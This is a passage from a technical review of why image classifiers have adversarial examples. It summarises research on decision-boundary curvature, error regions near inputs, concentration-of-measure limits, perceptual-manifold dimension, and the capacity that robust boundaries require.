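The curvature penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, so lower curvature probably contributes to robustness. But the penalty may also have changed the size of the gradient, which affects the margin too. The robustness figures also predate AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might lower them.

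*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reported that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls as adversarial training continues. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposed penalising an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, this bound is a sum of one term per layer, so it takes little computation.

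### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary itself, and they chose their directions by searching for nearby crossings. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they first looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then looked for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. The $m$-th search minimises

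$$\frac{1}{L(\theta, x+\delta_m, y)} + \kappa\,\|\delta_m\|_2,$$

subject to three conditions: the label must change, every pixel value must stay in its legal range, and $\delta_m$ must be at right angles to all earlier perturbations. The first term rewards a high loss and the second a short perturbation, while $\kappa$ sets the balance between them.

The following counts are calculated from their accuracy figures for the two networks described earlier, both ResNet-50s. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found a crossing within the stated distance.

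| Network and distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, within 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Standard, within 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial, within 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, within 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

The distance grows slowly after the first few directions. The perturbations became visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the other network.

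The boundary usually stayed close between these directions as well. The team followed 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace until the label changed. The distance varied smoothly, apart from a few cases where the boundary was much farther away. They counted only crossings within the legal pixel range, so the averages probably leave out the most distant ones. At least 40% of the mixtures had a crossing in that range for the standard network, and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. This many nearby crossings are still hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from thin spikes in the boundary.

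The results also rule out a boundary that is flat everywhere, because for every image the team found 50 directions that reach the boundary. If a linear classifier has one rival class, the first direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes, each image has at most nine flat boundaries, so an exact search would find at most nine directions, apart from small effects of the pixel limits.

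### Where the boundary bends

The team measured curvature on 50 of the images, with ten directions for each, using networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. Mean curvature was higher at boundary points between an image and its adversarial version than at points between two ordinary test images. For the network with standard training, the mean tended to be negative near images. But every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so a negative mean doesn't imply that the boundary bows outward in every direction.

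Curvature was more extreme in the subspaces the search found than in random ones. This helps reconcile the results with those of Fawzi and colleagues, because the boundary can look almost flat in most directions and still bend strongly in the ones an attacker would use. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to images. The two kinds of training differed less in random subspaces.

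The team checked earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature must equal one over the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was wrong by an average of 150 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where the right answer is 1. A 2016 formula by Ben Poole and colleagues was wrong by 0.1. All the errors reported for Poole's formula are consistent with it giving every curvature correctly but adding one spurious zero, a fault that hardly matters in high dimensions. CURE uses the curvature of the loss and was not based on either formula.

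Paiton and colleagues concluded that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture does. They compared ResNet-50 with the larger WideResNet-70-16. With standard training, the two had similar boundary distances. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundaries were farther away, but this difference was much smaller than the one between training methods. Both are residual networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about other designs, and the curvature check on the WideResNet covered only ten images and eight directions. Repeated MNIST training runs gave consistent results, but each CIFAR-10 network came from a single run.

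### Too flat or too curved

Xu and colleagues found that some studies blamed boundaries for being too flat and others for being too curved. The measurements better support the second view for networks with standard training, at least in the directions that attackers use. Adversarial training makes boundaries flatter and moves them away from the images, whereas it should make them more curved if flatness were the cause. Penalising curvature without adversarial examples also improves robustness.

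Removing curvature does not guarantee a large margin. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the bound from the 2018 paper becomes $c/\|g\|$, the margin formula for a linear classifier. That margin can still be tiny if the slope, $\|g\|$, is steep compared with $c$, which is the correct part of Goodfellow's linear explanation. A more curved function isn't necessarily safer, because a network can have both a steep slope and a curved boundary, and either can bring the boundary closer.

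### From distance to the risk of error

Distance matters for security because it determines how many inputs an attacker can push across the boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, made this precise for two classes and $L_2$ attacks of radius $r$. They start from the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label for every input and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. Two quantities compare a classifier $f$ with it:

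- The ordinary excess risk, $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$, is the error rate of $f$ on unaltered inputs minus the Bayes error rate.
- The adversarial excess risk, $\mathcal{E}_r(f)$, is the error rate of $f$ under the worst attack minus that same Bayes error rate.

A third quantity is purely geometric. The boundary susceptibility probability, $B_r(f)$, is the probability that a random input has a boundary within reach, so that $f$ gives both labels somewhere within distance $r$ of it. For every classifier and every distribution of data,

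$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f)\bigr) \le \mathcal{E}_r(f) \le \mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f).$$

If a classifier has an ordinary excess risk of 2% and 10% of inputs lie within reach of its boundary, its adversarial excess risk is between 6% and 12%.

The proof treats each input separately. If $f$ gives the same label everywhere within the attacker's reach, the attacker cannot change the prediction, and the excess risk equals the ordinary excess risk. If both labels are within reach, the attacker can always cause an error, whichever label is true. The Bayes classifier errs on any input with probability between 0 and one half, so the excess risk in this case is between one half and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the result.

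### Erasing a boundary or keeping it

A classifier with less decision boundary can be less vulnerable to adversarial examples, but it may misclassify more ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off on a short stretch of input space where the more probable label changes from one class to the other. Suppose each of the two parts of the stretch has a width of about $h$, and the probability of the first class is above one half by about $h^\beta$ in one part and below it by about the same amount in the other. The exponent $\beta$ describes how smoothly the probability varies. Because $h$ is less than 1, a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change over the same width.

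The classifier has two options. It can erase the boundary by giving the whole stretch one label, which is wrong on one of the parts. The cost is the width times the size of the swing, or about $h^{\beta+1}$. Or it can retain both labels, in which case every input within $r$ of the border is susceptible, at a cost of about $r$. Either way, each such stretch costs at least a constant times

$$\min\{h^{\beta+1},\, r\}.$$

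The two costs are equal when $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. Narrower fluctuations are cheaper to erase, and wider ones are cheaper to keep.

This explains why the least smooth direction determines the adversarial cost. Suppose the class probabilities vary gently along most coordinates but sharply along one. In the worst case, all the fluctuations lie along the sharp coordinate, where they are most costly to erase, and an $L_2$ attacker can apply the whole perturbation there. Smoothness in the other coordinates doesn't make those borders any safer.

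The total also depends on how many fluctuations the data can contain. Zhang and colleagues limit this with a margin exponent, $\alpha$, where "margin" refers to probabilities, not distance: the share of inputs whose class probability is within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. Writing $\beta_-$ for the smoothness of the roughest coordinate, the smallest achievable adversarial cost in the worst case grows as

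$$r^{\beta_-(1+\alpha)/(\beta_-+1)} \quad \text{when } \alpha\beta_- < 1.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_- = 1/2$, this is $r^{2/3}$, so making the attack radius 1,000 times smaller makes the cost only 100 times smaller. When $\alpha\beta_-$ is above 1, the cost is proportional to $r$.

Learning from $n$ examples adds a statistical error that shrinks as $n^{-\bar\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\bar\beta+d)}$, where $\bar\beta$ is the harmonic mean of the smoothness in all directions. Extra smoothness in the smoother directions speeds up learning but leaves the exponent of the adversarial error unchanged. More data doesn't remove the adversarial error, because in the worst case it remains even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

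These rates need stronger assumptions than the inequality for excess risk. The inputs must fill the cube $[0,1]^d$, with a density nowhere close to zero. Natural images occupy only a thin part of pixel space, and few of them are ambiguous between classes such as cat and truck, so the rates do not show that image classifiers must be vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether boundary susceptibility explains why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than others.

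Under similar assumptions, they also prove that the best ordinary accuracy and the best robustness can be incompatible. In a one-dimensional example with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $r = n^{-1/2}$, the best possible adversarial excess risk shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$. If the classifier must also learn at the best ordinary rate, its adversarial excess risk can shrink only as $n^{-1/3}$. With a million training examples, that risk is about 1.8 times as large, ignoring constants. The more accurate classifier follows finer fluctuations in the class probabilities, and each one it follows adds another decision boundary that an attacker can reach.

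## Why regions of error lie close to ordinary inputs

A network with standard training mislabels few ordinary images, yet Paiton and colleagues found an input that the network mislabels very close to almost every image they tried. This is possible because, in thousands of dimensions, a region can contain a tiny share of the inputs and still pass close to nearly all of them. On a sheet of paper, by contrast, a blot that covers 1% of the sheet is far from most of it.

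### What errors in random noise imply

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that image classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies of a correctly labelled image that the classifier gets wrong, where each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value. This assumes that the noise never changes the true label.

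If the decision boundary is flat, $\mu$ determines the margin $r$. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the input has, and the classifier errs when it exceeds $r$. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, we get $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, or

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

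With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. Unlike this distance, the typical length of the noise vector, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, grows with the dimension $d$. In three dimensions it is 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy copy. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, it is 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

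Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The team concluded that these networks' adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from how often the networks fail in noise, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

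The plotted results are medians over groups of 50 images, and single images can fit the formula badly. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting the label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to target any class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

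The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers curved boundaries. Among all regions that contain a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, one with a flat edge is farthest from the other copies. So for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error.

This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the clean image. Suppose a classifier labels everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything beyond that wrongly. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noisy copies' distances from the clean image vary little around 5.54, so about 1% of the copies fall outside the correct region. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that clean images have adversarial examples. The evidence that they do is the measured fit to the flat-boundary formula.

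If adversarial errors and errors in noise are linked, reducing one should reduce the other. Adversarial training did lower error rates in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to the network violating their linear assumption. Errors in noise are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

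### Two concentric spheres

The same question arises for errors within the data distribution, since noisy images are not ordinary inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial dataset whose data manifold is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point lies on.

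"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A version of PGD that rescales the input to its original length after every step, to keep it on its sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. But 0.18 is not especially small compared with the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

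In a random two-dimensional slice, the network's boundary ran almost exactly halfway between the two circles, but in a slice through two adversarial directions, the network mislabelled the whole outer circle. An error region can therefore extend a long way and still have so little volume that none of 20 million random points falls inside it.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier on this dataset. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

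$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost to the equator. For $n = 500$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10 at an error rate of 1%. Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold, to one in 10 million, raises that limit only to 0.23.

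Architecture made little difference to the relationship between a network's error rate and the average distance to the nearest error. The 60 networks tested had three designs, ranging from a single hidden layer to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit. On this dataset, a better architecture can move errors substantially farther away only by reducing the error rate.

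A network can avoid errors entirely. The single-layer design squares the outputs of its hidden units, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. With unlimited fresh training data, all 500 fell within this range. With a million training examples, more than 300 fell outside it, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

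When the team started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst loss rose, because higher confidence on typical points improves the training objective and rare points barely affect it.

The limit for spheres does not apply to real digits. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region with a flat edge, placed along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its errors were only 1.3 away, so its error rate on clean digits doesn't imply such small margins. They placed a second region along a direction in which the digits vary little. It contained 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 away on average, much like the tilted boundaries that Tanay and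 Griffin described.

### Impossibility results and their assumptions

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit for a broader family of data. They assume that a generator $g$ produces every image from a latent vector $z$, a list of $k$ independent standard normal numbers, and that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest version, this means it has a Lipschitz constant $L$:

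$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|_2.$$

Any classifier of images also divides the latent vectors into classes. With two equally common classes, a flat cut through the middle keeps the vectors farthest from the border, and even then 95% of them lie within a distance of 2 from it. Because $g$ is smooth, at least 95% of images are then within $2L$ of an image that has the other label and that the generator can also produce. If $L$ is 1 and we scale the data so that a typical image has a norm of about $\sqrt{k}$, this distance is 20% of the norm for $k = 100$ and 2% for $k = 10{,}000$.

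The same argument gives a reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, most images have a single small perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels.

According to *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020), Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that adversarial examples are inescapable for certain classes of problems on the sphere or the cube. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that proofs of this type rely on most points of a high-dimensional region being near its edge. In a uniformly filled ball with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the outer 0.1% of the radius contains about 95% of the volume. If natural images sit near the centre of their class's region, the proofs do not explain why those images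 have adversarial examples.

Human vision is also hard to reconcile with the limit that Fawzi and colleagues derived, which covers every way of dividing images into classes, including a person's. The limit holds even with unlimited training data, as *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) notes. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. They mention that a generator that uses a different function for each class could avoid this limit. If the classes are well separated, its output jumps from one to another, and a perturbation has to be large enough to cross the gap.

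The calculated limits on robustness are also far above what networks achieve. The team trained a generator with $k = 100$ on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. Their theorem implies that a perturbation of at most 10% of the typical image norm changes the label for at least a quarter of the images. A perturbation of 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for one with standard training. Even if the assumptions hold, most of the vulnerability comes from the networks rather than the limit.

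### Regions the training data leave undetermined

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, which occur near virtually every input but which a test set would almost never hit. Later work supports the claim about low probability more than the claim about pockets. Ford and colleagues drew slices of image space through a clean image, an error caused by noise and an error found by PGD. In their main examples, both errors belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge, although some other slices looked more complicated. Errors on the spheres dataset were also rare but lay in large regions, and the crossings that Paiton and colleagues traced also suggest that errors are not confined to small pockets.

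The rarity may come from the shape of the data. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasised codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the data manifold. If the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent ways, the codimension is about 3,050. A boundary can separate the classes perfectly on the manifold and still pass very close to the manifold in any of the directions that lead off it, because the training examples hardly constrain the boundary there.

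*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) contrasts this explanation with earlier ones based only on the input dimension. Even when the manifold has few dimensions, the set of all points within a small distance of it has as many dimensions as the input space. Covering that set takes far more training examples than covering the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that adversarial training on balls around the data points therefore uses samples inefficiently.

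This cannot be the whole explanation, since the spheres network made errors on the manifold itself. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele showed in 2019 that ordinary adversarial images lie off the manifold, and argued that those on it are generalisation errors, the same failures that lower clean accuracy.

Fawzi and colleagues measured how much farther away errors are when they must lie on the manifold, which they treated as the set of images their CIFAR-10 generator could produce. They searched for the nearest change of label both on the manifold and without that restriction. For each search, the table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images had a label change, as a percentage of the typical image norm.

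| CIFAR-10 network | Any direction | Along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, standard training | 0.023% | 0.48% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 0.020% | 0.59% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% |

For the networks with standard training, the nearest label change was 20 to 30 times closer when the search could leave the manifold. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest label change by a factor of ten when any direction was allowed, but by only 1.4 along the manifold, so its benefit was mostly in directions in which natural images do not vary. The generator only approximates the real data, and a search may miss the nearest point, but these differences are large.

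They also proved that the gap is avoidable in principle. If a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image on the manifold, the smallest change in any direction that alters the label is at least half as large as the smallest such change along the manifold. In practice, it is hard to find that nearest image and to know the manifold well enough to look for it.

Errors within the training distribution can still be close in another sense. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (*Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, 2021) searched for them without gradients, using an evolutionary method that tries many small changes and concentrates on the most promising. They rendered about 500,000 images of 3D objects in 11 categories, drawing camera and lighting settings from fixed ranges, so any new setting within those ranges gives an image from the training distribution.

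Starting from images that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, the search found an error in 71% of cases by moving the camera, on average by 1.8% of its range. Changing the lighting produced an error in 42% of cases. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was more vulnerable to camera moves, which produced errors in 85% of cases.

These networks correctly classified only 58% to 82% of new views of the objects they had trained on, so errors were not rare. A slight camera move can change many pixel values, which makes the distances hard to compare with an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget. Madan and colleagues interpret the errors as support for the theory that most data lies near the true class boundaries in high dimensions. But moving a camera around a chair doesn't bring the chair closer to being a table, so the experiment shows that such errors exist,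 not that they have this cause.

Their artificial data fits the theory better. In one class every coordinate was a random number between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. Networks with over 99% accuracy had an error near almost every test point until the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data required almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million examples were not enough. Even sufficient data did not guarantee robustness. One robust 20-dimensional network stayed robust after retraining on newly drawn examples, with an attack success rate of 8%, but retraining from new initial weights raised that rate to 99%.

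### How much of the input space a network accepts

The work described so far asks how errors surround the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, however unlike a photograph they are. They define the perceptual manifold of class $c$ as the set of inputs that the network places in that class with high confidence:

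$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives the class.

To draw a sample, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeat two operations until the confidence exceeds 0.9: move the image in the direction that most increases the class's log-probability, then clip the pixel values to their legal range. A million samples per class give an estimate of the region's dimension. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

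$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50.

A second measure estimates the dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension grows. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so the measure gives only a lower bound on the dimension for the networks. The table shows participation ratios for networks without adversarial training, including CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions.

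| Network and input | Input dimensions | Perceptual manifold | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

By the nearest-neighbour measure, natural CIFAR-10 images have about 20 dimensions, while the WideResNet's perceptual manifolds have at least 500. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the cat region fills almost the whole input space, any photograph of a truck must be close to it.

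They illustrate the idea with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$, placed at random in a space of dimension $D$. If the root mean square of its radii is $R$, the expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks steadily as $d$ grows. The second is the distance by which the point overshoots the ellipsoid in the remaining directions. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, so the distance fell from about 22 to 7. The smaller distance is still about 70 times the typical margin of a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, so the ellipsoid model predicts the trend correctly but does not explain why adversarial examples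 are so close.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 ranged from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. The average participation ratio of the most robust networks was about 250, still far above that of natural images. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust ones were recognisable. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. ImageNet networks followed the same trends.

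Starting the samples from noise probably strongly influences these estimates. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about $3{,}072/(1 + 0.003072) \approx 3{,}063$, almost exactly the value for the standard network. A small change to a noise image is enough to make that network confident, so its samples remain mostly the noise they started from. Their frequency spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. With CLIP, a prompt of random letters gave the same dimension as a description of a bedroom.

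If the search started instead from natural images of other classes and changed them just as little, the samples would keep most of those images' variance pattern, and the participation ratio would probably be close to 10. Salvatore and colleagues started from natural images in one check, for the truck class. The distances they found were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. This supports using noise to measure distance, but it does not test the estimate of dimension.

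In the strict mathematical sense, all of these regions have the full 3,072 dimensions, including those of robust networks. The network's confidence varies continuously, so if an image is above the threshold, all sufficiently similar images are too. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples vary, which depends on how they were drawn. A value of 3,060 shows that confident "cats" lie close to noise images of every kind. But this closeness is itself a form of adversarial vulnerability, so it is less clear that it explains why photographs are vulnerable.

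The two predictions are also less independent than they seem. The noise images have a total variance of $3{,}072/12 = 256$, while the squared distance from noise to the perceptual manifold ranged from near zero to about 600. A search that moves only a short distance leaves the noise, and so the participation ratio, almost unchanged, whereas one that moves far can replace most of the noise with patterns that the samples share, which lowers the ratio. Some of the correlation between distance and dimension would therefore appear even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

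The correlation with robust accuracy does not establish a cause either. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training could separately increase robustness and compress the perceptual manifolds. A direct test would penalise the dimension without using adversarial examples, much as CURE penalised curvature. The relationship is also loose. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43%, but the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples still looked like noise.

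## What flexibility a robust boundary requires

Training can only find boundaries that the model can represent. If every accurate boundary it can represent passes close to the data, no training method will produce a robust classifier, and the model needs more capacity.

### A task that a flat boundary solves badly

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard constructed a task of this kind in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Each image has $\sqrt{d}$ by $\sqrt{d}$ pixels and contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Pixels on the line start at 1 and the rest start at 0. A small amount $a$ is then added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line and would hardly notice the difference in brightness.

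A linear classifier cannot use the direction. Apart from the brightness shift, both classes have the same average image, because each pixel lies on the line equally often. But a linear classifier can add up the pixels:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i x_i - 1.$$

This score is $+\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every vertical image and $-\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every horizontal one, so the classifier classifies every image correctly. Its weight vector has length 1, so the margin is also $\sqrt{d}\,a$. For 2-by-2 images with $a = 0.05$, the margin is 0.1.

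A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the left column of a 2-by-2 image and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are the right column, both from top to bottom, the team's quadratic classifier is

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3).$$

Each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so the brightness shift cancels. The score is $+1$ for vertical lines and $-1$ for horizontal ones. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make one of the diagonal pairs equal. The smallest perturbation that does this moves both pixels of a pair by 0.5 towards each other and has an $L_2$ norm of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. This margin is seven times that of the linear classifier, and it stays the same as $a$ shrinks. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy, so no test on unaltered images would reveal the difference.

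Fawzi and colleagues proved that the margin depends on a quantity they call distinguishability, which measures how far apart the two classes are for a given family of classifiers. For linear classifiers, it is the distance between the class means, $m_1$ and $m_2$. If the classes are equally common, the average distance from an input to the boundary, $\rho$, satisfies

$$\rho \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_1 - m_2\|_2 + 4MR,$$

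where $M$ is the largest norm of any input and $R$ is the classifier's error rate. In the line task, half the distance between the means is exactly $\sqrt{d}\,a$, so no linear classifier without errors can have a larger average margin than $f_{\text{lin}}$. For quadratic classifiers, distinguishability depends on the average products of pairs of pixels. In the 2-by-2 task it is $2 + 8a$, which stays above 2 however small $a$ becomes. Both results are upper limits, so a large distinguishability leaves room for a robust classifier but does not guarantee that training will find one.

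The team also compared SVMs on MNIST 4s and 5s, using 2,000 training images scaled to unit length. An SVM with a polynomial kernel can learn a curved boundary. One with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel computes its score from bumps centred on training examples, and narrower bumps make it more flexible.

| SVM | Test error | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
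| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF, wide bumps | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| RBF, narrow bumps | 0.5% | 0.32 |

On average, a training digit was 0.72 away from the nearest digit of the other class. A boundary halfway between such neighbours would have a margin of about 0.36, and the most flexible SVM came close to that. The SVM margins were estimated from attacks and may be too high. Fawzi and colleagues tuned each SVM's regularisation by cross-validation. Without that tuning, extra flexibility might have reduced the margin, as it did when Tanay and Griffin's unregularised SVM tilted its boundary to fit noise.

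Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of why robust boundaries need flexibility. The inputs that an $L_\infty$ attacker can reach from one training example form a box around it, so a robust boundary has to separate boxes, which can require a much more complicated shape than separating points. Suppose one class has examples at $(0, 0.5)$ and $(6, 0.5)$ and the other has one at $(3, -0.5)$. The horizontal axis separates these three points. But if the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The squares don't overlap, but the middle one reaches up to a height of 0.5 and the outer two reach down to $-0.5$, so no straight line separates them. The boundary has to rise over the middle square and come down again on either side.

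### The law of robustness

These examples show that a model can be too rigid, but not how much capacity a dataset of natural images would require. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived an estimate for regression, where a function $f$ with $p$ parameters predicts numerical labels between $-1$ and $1$. Part of each label is random noise with an average variance of $\sigma^2$, so no function can predict new labels with a mean squared error below $\sigma^2$. If the error on the $n$ training examples is lower than that, by some amount $\epsilon$, the function must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such function satisfies

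$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\text{Lip}(f)$ is its Lipschitz constant and the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them with a function that is nowhere steep takes about $nd$.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- **Inputs.** The examples are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within roughly $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian data with a typical norm of 1 has this property, as does data spread evenly over a sphere.
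- **Parameters.** Their size grows at most polynomially with $n$ and $d$, and a small change in them has a limited effect on the output. Bubeck and Sellke proved that networks with three layers can escape the law if their weights may be arbitrarily large.
- **Noise.** The labels contain some noise. Without it, the true function might itself be smooth and need few parameters.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and a perfect fit:

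1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. To fit the labels, it has to equal $+1$ on about half the inputs and $-1$ on the rest.
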